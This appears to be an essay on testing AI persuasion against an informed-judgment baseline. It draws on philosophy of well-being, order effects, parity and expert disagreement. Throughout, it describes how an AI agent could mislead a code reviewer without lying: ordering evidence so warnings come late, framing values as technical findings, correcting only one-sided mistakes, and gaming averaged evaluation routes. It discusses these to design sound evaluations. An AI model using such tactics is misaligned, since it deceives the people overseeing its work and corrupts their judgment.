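A small version of the problem does arise when an AI's work is meant for people who know less than the evaluator. If an agent drafts a help page for new programmers, an expert cannot easily tell whether it would confuse them, and a newcomer who has read one draft knows too much to judge a second one fairly. The developer can give each draft to a different group of newcomers, test what they learned, and compare the scores, so nobody has to judge both drafts. Ways of life cannot be compared this way because there is no agreed test for them.

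Defenders of full information have replied that people can learn a lot about a life without living it, and that a ranking can be useful without being perfect. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine her ideal adviser leads to awkward problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. In 2009 Sobel, who had earlier attacked the full-information view, still considered informed-desire accounts of well-being the most plausible available, although he had not answered all the objections to them.

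These replies work best when one option is much better than the other. Nobody needs to have lived both lives to know that the reviewer's present job is better than forced labor. The replies are much less convincing in the convent example, where what she would come to value may determine which option is better.

### Too many facts and too many presentations

Don Loeb, writing in the same year as Rosati, argued that learning enough about every available life could take a person many lifetimes. We can imagine a mind that manages it, but what we know about human psychology may not tell us what such a mind would want. Loeb also rejected limiting the information to the science of the person's own time, because a person's good would then depend implausibly on when they lived.

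One answer is that more capable minds may not have the limits of human ones. Such a mind could be fully informed, but it would be less like the person it is supposed to represent. A code reviewer does not need full information, since Kumar and colleagues' AI judges did almost as well with a short, well-chosen excerpt as with the full source.

The dependence on present knowledge that Loeb objects to is also an advantage in code review. An explanation written today should not fail the test for leaving out a kind of attack that researchers discover next year, because the developer wants to know whether the agent misled the reviewer about what was knowable at the time.

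Another difficulty is that the same facts can be presented in many ways. *Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman, 1988) raises this objection to Brandt's requirement of vividness. Words, pictures and numbers can all convey a fact accurately and still move people differently, so "what she would want after vividly considering the facts" may not pick out one answer. For example, the reviewer could learn that the patch will charge one customer in 50,000 twice, that it will do this to 20 of the shop's million customers, or that one of the 20 will miss a rent payment as a result. If the first version leads her to approve the patch and the last leads her to reject it, the vividness requirement will not settle the matter.

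Showing the evaluator all three versions helps, though their order may affect her judgment. On a factual question, the developer can also check which format leads people to the right answer. For a trade-off between speed and double charges, the developer can at best choose a balanced format before seeing the agent's explanation and give it to every evaluator.

### Whether the informed self has authority

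Even if someone could be fully informed, Rosati doubts that the actual person would have to care what her informed self wanted. In an example from Norlin's review, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes them feel, her informed self needs empathy that the woman lacks. The informed self would then want her to be kinder, but the woman may be no more moved by this than a person who hates chocolate would be by the cravings of an imaginary self who loves it.

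Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, notes that an idealized counterpart may differ too much from the actual person for its preferences to be a reliable guide to her good. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, says that the goals used to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that personal ideals are part of what motivates people. If the blunt woman would like to be a better friend, her informed self's advice appeals to something she already cares about. This reply works only for people who have such an ideal.

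Railton's own solution is known as the *advice model*. It asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's circumstances. This repairs two faults in the simpler account:

- Learning changes people's tastes and abilities. Shemmer gives the example of an informed self who has developed a fine palate and wants expensive wine. She can see that the actual self would not enjoy it enough to justify the price, and so would not recommend it. Similarly, a reviewer who had mastered payment systems might be happy with terse code, but she would want the actual reviewer, who has to maintain it, to insist on comments.
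- A person who knows everything has no use for more information. The informed reviewer would not bother to run another test on the patch, but she would want the actual reviewer to run it.

A developer who has informed people evaluate an agent's work should therefore ask them what the actual reviewer ought to approve, rather than what they would approve for themselves.

Shemmer objects that the advice model leaves open how the informed self should arrive at her advice. She might perversely want to see the actual self suffer. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what Railton set out to define. She might also have changed in ways that the facts allow but do not require. In Shemmer's example, an informed self converts to a religion and wants the actual self to follow.

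Shemmer's remedy is to count only advice that the informed self could justify, at least in principle, to the actual self or to someone the actual self has reason to trust. A warning that a glass contains petrol instead of gin meets this condition, because the drinker already wants to stay alive. But if someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, an informed self who prefers vanilla could not justify recommending it unless vanilla served some goal the person already had. Most people would say that vanilla might still be good for that person. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either such intuitions or the desire-based theory.

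But Shemmer's condition looks like an advantage for judging persuasion. The informed reviewer can easily justify a warning about the 24-hour limit, since the actual reviewer already wants to avoid charging customers twice. If the informed reviewer had come to love a new programming language during her studies, the condition would stop her from treating that as a reason to reject the patch. The circularity also matters less here, because the developer is not trying to define a person's good and can tell the evaluators which goals to consider.

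Zhuang asks how anyone else could know what a person's informed self would want. Suppose David is miserable in a foreign country and about to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Would his informed self want him to go to the festival?

- If only the informed David could know, his good seems to rest on an unexplained preference, and the account becomes circular.
- If we infer the answer from David's present love of music, his good depends on his current state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that.
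- If we infer it from a love of music that he would acquire by becoming informed, it may give the actual David no reason to go.

A developer can accept the second answer. Railton wanted objective facts about value, but a test of persuasion can start from what the evaluator already cares about and correct her beliefs about how to get it.

### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* asks what justifies improving the evaluator. Sobel's 2009 reply sets out Enoch's analogy with a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery before checking the time, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could not make the watch wrong.

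The analogy between informing a reviewer and charging a device's battery clearly fits only some of the questions she faces. Suppose she is reviewing a patch to payment software. Whether the patch can charge a customer twice does not depend on her opinion, so giving her the payment company's rules makes her more reliable. But whether faster payments are worth a few double charges may have no answer apart from what people like her would conclude. If so, it is unclear what the extra information makes her more reliable about.

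Enoch argues that choosing the informed evaluator only because it might give more plausible results is ad hoc. David Lewis pointed out that people ordinarily seek information before deciding what is good for them. Enoch replies that this habit makes the most sense if they implicitly believe in values independent of their desires. He exempts theories that openly revise how people think about value from this objection. The exemption seems to cover the informed-judgment test, since a developer can propose the test as a standard without claiming that it captures what people already mean by a good decision.

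Sobel's main answer is that information gives people a more accurate idea of the option. If they want something only because they misunderstand it, they do not really want the thing as it is. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavors and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They can see that these steps improve the test without knowing the person's favorite in advance.

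The same reasoning applies to the trade-off between speed and double charges. A reviewer who thinks the payment company refuses duplicates forever misunderstands the patch she is approving. Telling her that the company refuses them for only 24 hours lets her judge what the patch actually does, even if no fact makes her final verdict correct.

But Sobel's rationale supports only changes that help people understand their options. It gives no direct reason to make the reviewer more patient, more generous or far more intelligent, or to have her reflect for a thousand years. Sobel says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot forecast accurately, and his 1994 argument suggests that no forecast could cover every life.

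A developer might instead give up on idealization and use people's actual wants. Raibley discusses Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives someone a strong desire for another dose every morning but no pleasure. If satisfying actual desires were enough for well-being, a steady supply would greatly improve the person's life. An AI system could do well by the same standard by creating easily satisfied wants. Information might not remove the craving either, so Raibley bases well-being on people's values instead of their desires.

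### Modest idealization

Several of these replies suggest a less idealized evaluator. *Modest idealization* starts with the actual person, corrects her false beliefs about the options and adds the available facts relevant to the choice. She keeps her abilities and goals, and she can still make mistakes. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account that required people to know only what they are capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes good conditions for judgment as requiring only that a person be free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Bernard Williams, in his account of reasons for action, required only the absence of false beliefs.

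The developer still has to decide which facts are relevant. A list of every fact that would change the reviewer's verdict would be too broad, since she might reject a sound patch after learning that it came from the agent of a company she dislikes. A safer list would cover what the patch does, how often it could fail and whom a failure would hurt. People with different interests in the outcome could check the list before the agent writes its explanation.

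An evaluator like this will sometimes be wrong, but the informed-judgment test can tolerate a good deal of error. When judgments are ratings on a single scale, the developer needs to know only whether the baseline falls above or below the midpoint between the evaluator's old rating, $p_0$, and her new one, $p_1$. If $\hat b$ is the estimated baseline and $\varepsilon$ is the largest plausible error, the result is secure when

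$$\left|\hat b-\frac{p_0+p_1}{2}\right|>\varepsilon.$$

For the selective explanation of the card patch, the midpoint was 5.5 and the reviewer's estimated rating with the missing facts was 2, so the explanation fails even if the estimate is off by 3 points. Her rating after unlimited reflection would supposedly have been 6, but an error of just over half a point could reverse that result, and nobody could estimate the outcome of unlimited reflection that precisely.

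How well the test holds up depends on what the evaluator would have to know.

| Judgment | Main difficulty | Usable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Can this patch charge a customer twice? | Finding the relevant records | A reviewer with the records |
| Are faster payments worth a few double charges? | The format of the facts may sway the verdict | Reviewers who all get the same balanced file |
| Is this help page clear to newcomers? | Informed people know too much | Separate groups of newcomers |
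| Should the reviewer enter a convent? | Each life changes the person judging it | Only a partial one |

A developer can check whether the assistant was accurate about the convent's rules, its costs and how many people leave. The reviewer could also stay there for a month before deciding, which would correct some of her expectations about daily life. If she then lost interest, that would be evidence that the assistant had oversold the convent. If she still wanted to join, that would be some evidence in the assistant's favor, but a month would not tell her how she would see her old life after twenty years as a nun. Even if informed versions of her disagreed about whether she should join, the assistant would still fail the test on any fact it had misrepresented.

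## When reflection depends on the order and framing of evidence

Informed versions of one person can disagree even when they know the same facts. Suppose a reviewer studies a complete file on the card patch, including complaints about past double charges and messages from customers whose payments failed. If she reads the complaints first, she sees the patch as a threat to people's money and rates it 3 out of 10. If she reads the messages first, she sees it as a repair with a small side effect and rates it 7. *Path dependence* means that a person's final judgment depends on the order in which they met the material or how it was framed.

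An explanation that raises her rating from 3 to 8 would therefore fail the informed-judgment test if the baseline evaluator read the complaints first, and pass if she read the messages first. An agent that arranges the file could choose the result without saying anything false or leaving anything out.

### When order cannot matter

Order makes no difference to someone who updates by Bayes' rule on evidence they are certain of. For a hypothesis $H$ and two pieces of evidence,

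$$P(H\mid E_1,E_2)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E_1\wedge E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1\wedge E_2)},$$

and swapping $E_1$ and $E_2$ changes nothing on the right-hand side. Say the reviewer starts with a credence of 0.5 that a patch is sound. Sound patches pass a certain test three times as often as unsound ones, and they trigger a certain warning half as often. If the two results are otherwise unrelated, a pass followed by a warning takes her from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.6. A warning followed by a pass takes her to 0.33 and then to 0.6.

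She still has to read to the end. If she approves patches above two thirds, an agent could show her the pass first so that she might run out of time before reaching the warning.

Evidence is often less definite than a test result. A glance at a blurry graph might change her credence in some claim $F$ without teaching her any fact she could state. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the glance changes her credence in $F$ to $y$, her new credence in any other claim $H$ is

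$$P'(H)=P(H\mid F)\,y+P(H\mid \neg F)\,(1-y).$$

Under this rule, the order of her experiences can affect her final credence. If one experience sets her credence in $F$ to 0.8 and the next sets it to 0.4, she ends at 0.4, whereas she ends at 0.8 if the order is reversed.

Lange (2000) gives the standard reply in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* As Cassell (2019) summarizes it in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, reversing the updates does not reverse the experiences behind them. For example, if someone starts with a credence of 0.5, moving to 0.8 multiplies her odds by 4, and dropping from there to 0.4 divides them by 6. In the reverse order, moving to 0.4 divides her odds by only 1.5, and rising to 0.8 multiplies them by 6. The two sequences therefore contain evidence of different strengths. If she met the original evidence in reverse,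 she would fall to about 0.14 and then rise to 0.4, the same credence she reached in the original order.

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg apply the same requirement, that order should not matter, to other people's opinions. Someone at 40% who reads a columnist at 80% might average the two and move to 60%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that, under some neutral assumptions, the order of reading is irrelevant only if the reader multiplies the two probabilities for each possibility and rescales the results to sum to 100%, which here gives about 73%.

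But the strength of an experience can depend on what a person already believes. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that Jeffrey's rule cannot both respect this dependence and make the order of evidence irrelevant. Suppose a dashboard light looks green, and the reviewer's credence that the tests passed rises from 0.5 to 0.9. She then learns that the light is broken. Whether the light is broken has no bearing on whether the tests passed, so Jeffrey's rule leaves her at 0.9. If she had learned about the fault first, she would have ignored the light and stayed at 0.5.

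A reviewer can avoid this by treating "the light looked green" as a fact and updating on that, but she has to remember what she saw as well as the impression it left. If she remembers only the impression, an agent could exploit this by showing her an impressive graph long before mentioning its flaws.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral judgments are harder to compare with an ideal because nobody knows how strongly one example should count for or against a principle. Researchers can still check whether people reach the same judgment when they see the examples in a different order.

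Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman did this with the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch case, a person diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the Push case, a person shoves a hiker into its path. The *Doctrine of the Double Effect* holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them, and many philosophers use it to explain why pushing seems worse.

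In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and also affected the principles philosophers endorsed afterward. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Instead of the Push case, some participants saw a Drop case, in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path.

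| | Switch first | Push or Drop first |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch the same (follow-up, everyone) | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same (follow-up, everyone) | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers endorsing the Doctrine (2012) | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers endorsing the Doctrine (follow-up) | 59% | 62% |

Most of the shift came from Switch. Its average rating was 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, on a scale where 7 is extremely bad. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems.

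Wording had an even larger effect. Participants were told that a disaster was expected to kill a group of people, and they chose between a program certain to save some of them and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options stated how many would be saved. People who had just answered a similar question with the opposite wording were closer to an even split, so seeing both versions seems to reduce the effect.

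These results are weaker evidence of path dependence than they first appear. The informed-judgment test depends on what people think after they have seen everything, and most of the ratings were made before that point. Someone who judges Switch differently after reading Push may have learned something from Push. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) distinguishes such learning from a genuine ordering effect. It also argues that a principle strict enough to discredit intuitions on these grounds would also discredit memory and testimony.

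The question about the Doctrine is the cleanest measure because it came after all the cases, and its order effect disappeared in the follow-up. The first study had found an even larger effect when a second pair of cases pushed in the same direction. Rini reports in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that about two thirds of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine with one arrangement and less than one third with the other. The follow-up did not repeat that setup, so it remains uncertain how much order affects people's final principles.

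Rini also finds it strange that order had any effect on philosophers, who could have repeated the opinions they already held about such famous cases. She argues that the studies captured fleeting or unsettled reactions. The philosopher John Rawls excluded such reactions in 1951 by requiring a "considered judgment" to be stable over time. But 40% of the philosophers in the follow-up said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem beforehand, and order affected them no less than the others. They may have been wrong about how stable their opinions were, in which case a developer cannot find stable evaluators just by asking.

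*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues from earlier research that order changes judgments only of normally acceptable actions, and only when they come immediately after an unacceptable one. If so, a persuader can use order more effectively to turn a reviewer against a reasonable trade-off than to win her over to a bad one. For example, an agent that wanted her to reject a rival's patch could first describe a company that knowingly overcharged its customers.

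### Whether reflection makes people agree

Quick reactions might matter less if long reflection corrected them. In *reflective equilibrium*, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. Critics have objected since the 1970s that people who start with different views will reach different conclusions. Some add that even one person could reach different conclusions, depending on the order of the adjustments.

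Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested convergence with a computer model. A simulated person starts with some commitments, picks the theory that scores best, revises the commitments in light of it, and repeats. The score for commitments $C$ and theory $T$, given initial commitments $C_0$, is

$$Z=0.55\,A(C,T)+0.35\,S(T)+0.10\,F(C\mid C_0).$$

Here $A$ measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, $S$ measures how much the theory systematizes with few principles, and $F$ measures how close the commitments remain to the initial ones.

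In one example, the simulated person believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that a bystander must not push a man in front of it. The principle "let five die if saving them requires killing one" fits the judgments about framing and pushing but conflicts with the one about diverting. With these weights, the person adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Someone who cared more about keeping their initial judgments might reject the principle instead.

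Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments and gave each one two random starting points. Reflective equilibrium did not lead to a unique result, but it increased agreement. Freivogel concludes that it can justify several views, but not just any view.

This is only modest reassurance about a persuader who controls the order of evidence, because the simulated people had all the arguments from the start and the only path dependence came from random choices between equally good adjustments. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, reports a less hopeful result from a different model. Every simulated person reached an equilibrium, but communities rarely converged on a small number of them. The two findings are compatible, since people can move closer together and still disagree about a lot.

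A developer using this method would also have to decide which judgments to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a view that admits any opinion, while Rawls admitted only considered judgments.

### Carlsmith's objection

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people cannot avoid such choices by appealing to what they would value under ideal conditions. There are many ways to idealize someone, and choosing one is itself a value judgment.

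One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might consider it brainwashing before reading it but would consider it a revelation afterward. Full information seems to include the novel, but it is unclear whether the altruist should trust the self who has read it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for idealizing someone, and finds problems with each:

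- The developer could look for a procedure that is best whatever the person's values. But facts alone do not determine how much weight to give simple principles over strong intuitions, or whether people judge better when they are calm.
- The person could choose by their present preferences. But these may conflict, and the person might later see that they were mistaken.
- The person could use the procedure they would choose after ideal reflection. But this is circular, and even a brainwashed person might endorse the process that brainwashed them.

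Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the informed-judgment test to reveal a person's true values. A developer only needs to prevent the agent from using the choice of how the baseline evaluator will reflect to excuse its own influence. Someone has to make that choice, but the agent can't use it as an excuse if it has no say in it.

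Carlsmith also expects idealized selves to agree on some things, however they reflect. Few of them, for example, would devote their lives to eating bricks. Looking for such agreement might make the test less dependent on any one procedure.

### Limiting the persuader's control

The developer could accept only results that hold for every reasonable route through the material. Let $b_r$ be the baseline rating after route $r$. If an explanation raises the reviewer's rating from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it passes when

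$$\min_r b_r>\frac{p_0+p_1}{2}$$

and fails when even the highest $b_r$ is below that midpoint. Otherwise, the test gives no result and the developer needs another way to decide.

Some path dependence is harmless under this rule. Suppose reviewers who see the full file on the card patch give ratings between 1 and 4, depending on the order of the evidence. The selective explanation raised the rating from 3 to 8, so it fails whatever the order. If the ratings are instead 3 and 7, as in the opening example, the test gives no result.

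The developer can rarely check every route. Three documents can be read in six orders, but ten can be read in more than 3.6 million. The developer can try a few very different orders, each with a separate group of reviewers, but an agent that arranged the real file might still find an effective order the developer never tried. Stability also does not show that a judgment is right, since every reader may end up an egoist if every route includes Carlsmith's novel.

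Averaging over routes always gives a result, and it works well when order only adds noise. For example, if each document comes first equally often, any advantage of coming first should mostly cancel out. But the average depends on which routes the developer counts. Suppose four routes lead to a rating of 2 and two lead to 8. The average is 4, so an explanation that raises the rating from 3 to 8 fails. If someone adds four slight variations on the routes that lead to 8, the average rises to 5.6 and the same explanation passes. An agent that can propose routes could therefore change the result, and so could a developer who doesn't notice that several routes are nearly identical.

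The evaluator could also choose her reading order before the agent writes anything, for example the payment company's rules first, then the test logs, and the agent's explanation last. This keeps the agent from arranging the file and gives the choice to the person whose judgment is at stake. She may still choose poorly, by putting the evidence for her existing view first or by not realizing that the order will affect her. Carlsmith's worry about present preferences applies here too, so she should be free to change her plan if she finds a gap in the file, but not merely because the agent suggests it.

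For an ordinary code review, choosing the reading order beforehand takes little enough effort to do every time. For important decisions, the developer could also have other reviewers read the same file in random orders. If their verdicts varied widely with the order, the first reviewer's approval would be weak evidence of what an informed person would conclude, even though the agent did not control what she read first.

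## Questions without a settled informed answer

Informed reviewers can disagree even when they have read the same file in the same order. More evidence might bring them together, but some questions may have no single answer for the informed-judgment test to use. A standard can be missing for four reasons:

| Why there is no agreed standard | Example from judging AI work | What might help |
|---|---|---|
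| The truth exists, but nobody can check it yet | An agent says its database design will cope with the shop's traffic in three years | Waiting, or a trial with simulated traffic |
| Experts disagree about the evidence | A model reviews 12 trials and concludes that a drug works, but specialists who have read the same trials are split | Better trials |
| The answer depends on values | A patch makes payments faster but charges a few customers twice | Agreement on priorities, if people can reach it |
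| The options may not be fully comparable | A model drafts one witty museum audio guide and one solemn one | Perhaps only a choice |

An agent can gain by passing off one kind of question as another. If it persuades the reviewer that the database design is a matter of taste, she may never check its prediction. She may also defer to its preference for speed if it presents that preference as a technical finding, even though it has no special authority on what to prefer. She can guard against both by asking what observation would prove the agent wrong.

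### Options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes them as different in kind but in the same neighborhood of value overall, with each typically better in some respects.

*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) defends this idea with two arguments. Suppose an editor thinks neither audio guide is better than the other.

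- **Small improvements.** The model fixes a clumsy sentence in the witty guide, which makes it slightly better. If the guides had been equally good, the witty one would now be better than the solemn one. But the editor may reasonably still think that neither is better, so they were not equal.
- **Chaining.** Imagine a witty guide so bad that the solemn one is clearly better. Now improve its jokes a little at a time until it matches the real one. No single small improvement seems able to make two comparable guides incomparable, so the real guides are comparable too.

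The chaining argument is the less secure of the two, because similar reasoning suggests that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap of sand. Some philosophers, including John Broome, instead explain these cases by saying that "better" is vague. Chang replies that when options are vague, uncertain or incomparable, the relation between them always permits a coin toss, whereas in a hard choice only an outside reason, such as saving time, could justify one. That seems too strong, because Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, lists choosing between cereal and a doughnut among Chang's examples of hard choices, and tossing a coin over breakfast seems harmless even for someone with plenty of time.

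According to Cheng's write-up of a February 2025 talk, Chang applied parity to AI and argued that AI design involves two mistakes about human values. One is to replace a value with a measurable stand-in, as when a hiring system looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff. The other is to assume that one of two options must be better unless they are equal. Training on a single reward number builds in this assumption, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

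Chang wants AI systems to recognize hard choices and ask people to make them. People can then *commit* to an option or *drift* into it. Committing means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, which, in Chang's view, makes the option more valuable. Someone who drifts chooses without doing this. If the editor commits to wit, the witty guide becomes the better one for her museum. A machine might predict her commitment, but Chang argues that if she never makes it, the machine's values will no longer match hers.

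Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simplified versions of such systems. One version would flag hard choices for a hiring committee and adjust its later rankings to reflect the committee's answer. The team is also prototyping an app that guides people through the values at stake in a personal choice and asks what they are willing to commit to.

Parity creates a problem for the informed-judgment test. If a fully informed editor would consider the guides on a par, an agent that convinces the actual editor that the witty one is better has moved her away from the informed view. But if she then commits to wit, the agent can say she ended up with the right answer. The developer can instead check whether the agent presented the choice as open. Asking "Do you want visitors to laugh or to reflect?" leaves the commitment to her, but inventing a decisive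 advantage for the witty guide hides that she has a choice to make.

### Which experts belong in the baseline

When specialists disagree about the drug trials, a developer can decide what counts as the informed answer by choosing whom to ask. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem. Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally likely to answer it correctly. In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen thinks each should be about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own.

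Adam Elga defends a general version of this view, on which people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly objects that it also matters who reasoned well from the evidence. Kelly may be right, but a developer who needs a panel probably can't tell which specialist reasoned well, so equal weight is a sensible default among peers.

The developer still has to decide who the peers are, and the usual advice is to judge people's reliability independently of the disputed question. For the drug, the developer could choose specialists who predicted the results of earlier trials well, whatever they think of this one. There is no such record for moral questions, and Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so each has little independent reason to consider the other a peer. For a choice between speed and double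 charges, a better reason to include someone may be that the decision affects them.

Counting expert opinions can also mislead. Suppose six specialists think the drug works and four think it doesn't, and the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all ten judged independently and each is right 70% of the time, the probability that the drug works is 84%. If each is right only 55% of the time, the probability is 60%. If the six are repeating one colleague's opinion while the other four judged independently, the six count as one specialist, and the probability falls to 7% if each independent opinion is right 70% of the time.

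### Three rules for a divided panel

Suppose the shop has two patches to choose from. Patch A retries payments quickly and charges a few customers twice, while patch B is slower and charges nobody twice. Ten reviewers, all suitable for the baseline, read the complete file. Six favor A and four favor B. An agent's explanation then changes another reviewer's confidence that A is the better choice. The developer could judge the change by one of three rules:

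- **Unanimity** gives a verdict only if all ten informed reviewers agree.
- **Majority** treats A as the informed answer, so any move toward A passes.
- **Matching the spread** passes a change that brings her confidence closer to 60%, the share of informed reviewers who favor A.

| Change in her confidence in A | Unanimity | Majority | Matching the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 60% | No verdict | Passes | Passes |
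| 30% → 95% | No verdict | Passes | Fails |
| 80% → 60% | No verdict | Fails | Passes |

If the panel must be unanimous, one eccentric panelist can block every verdict, which lets an agent push the reviewer as far as it likes in either direction without failing the test. The rule is still useful for narrower questions. If all ten panelists agree that A will charge some customers twice, an explanation that convinces the reviewer otherwise fails.

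The majority rule lets an agent make a person almost certain of something that four in ten informed people reject. A majority can also arise by chance. If informed reviewers in general were evenly divided, a panel of ten would still have at least six on one side about 75% of the time, and the agent could then push people toward whichever side happened to have more reviewers on the panel.

Matching the spread rules out some of this overconfidence, depending on where the reviewer starts. A reviewer who moves from 20% to 95% passes, because her distance from 60% shrinks from 40 points to 35. The developer could require her to finish close to 60%, but that share is uncertain by about 15 points with a panel of ten, or 5 points with a panel of 100.

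A more serious problem appears when the developer applies the rule to many people. Suppose that, of 1,000 reviewers with different priorities, 600 would favor A if fully informed and 400 would favor B. An agent moves them all to 60% confidence in A. If each then approves the patch they think is probably better, all 1,000 choose A, and the rule has eliminated the disagreement it was meant to respect.

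On a question of values, then, the 60% describes the group and is a poor target for any one person. The developer could check that about 60% of reviewers still favor A after hearing from the agent, then ask a sample of them to reconsider with the full file to see whether each gives the same answer. On a factual question, such as whether the drug works, the developer needs a probability that accounts for how reliable and independent the specialists are, and that probability may be far from 60%.

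### Correcting facts and showing the range of opinion

An agent can still help the reviewer when informed people disagree about patches A and B. Suppose she favors A because she thinks customers get their money back within an hour of a double charge, when it takes ten days. Correcting her passes the accuracy test whichever patch she then prefers. But the agent could steer her toward A by correcting only the mistakes that favor B, so it should correct mistakes that favor either patch.

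The agent can also tell her how informed opinion divides, which is a fact she can be right or wrong about. If she thought nine of the ten panelists favored A and learns that six do, her belief about the panel becomes accurate. She needs their reasons too, since the numbers alone may encourage her to follow the majority.

### Helping people state a shared view

Another legitimate kind of help is putting people's own views into words. The best-known experiment tested the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted statements for the group, and another predicted how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticized a draft, and the system revised it.

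According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were also less divided afterward. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

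Greater agreement does not show that anyone's judgment improved. The system also searches for statements that people will endorse, so it has much the same incentive as an agent rewarded for approval. That incentive is safer here because participants are judging whether a statement expresses their own views, and they can compare it with what they wrote before the system produced anything. This comparison does not help them judge whether the statement's factual claims are true.

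A shared statement can also hide disagreement. If the ten reviewers endorsed "launch A and monitor it carefully", a reader might not realize that four of them still preferred B. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Volpe notes that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus.

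Other systems show more of the disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. It also describes work by Fish and colleagues (2025) on choosing a set of statements that represents a range of opinions proportionally. For the divided panel, that set would include the case for B.

*Habermolt* presents a successor to the Habermas Machine in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so that participants don't have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. But a representative can only predict what a person would say, and if Chang is right about commitment, the person still has to make the hard choices.

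The people who use these systems may not be typical, either. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. The range of opinion such a system reports could therefore leave out many people who distrust it.

### Even-handedness and lopsided evidence

AI companies have to decide how their models should answer political questions on which informed people disagree. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer political opinions. Anthropic also asks Claude to try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But under the constitution, being deliberately vague to avoid controversy is a breach of honesty.

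OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The February 2025 version asked them not to steer users with an agenda, and in October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version organized around five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows a model to point out considerations the user has overlooked and help them reflect. The model must not treat its prediction of their conclusion as "a decision the user has already made". This is close to Chang's point that predicting a commitment cannot replace making one.

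People rarely ask a model outright how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, such requests made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. More often, people asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue. So any influence Claude has on votes probably comes mostly from how it answers those questions.

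*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a more exact rule, *maximum equal approval*. The model should give the answer that the most people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, as long as the same percentage of each side approves. The rule gives each side equal standing whatever its size, so the four reviewers who favor B would count as much as the six who favor A.

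Taken literally, the rule ranks an answer approved by 70% of each side above one approved by 90% of one side and 80% of the other, even though more people on both sides approve of the second. Allowing a small gap between the two sides' approval rates would fix this.

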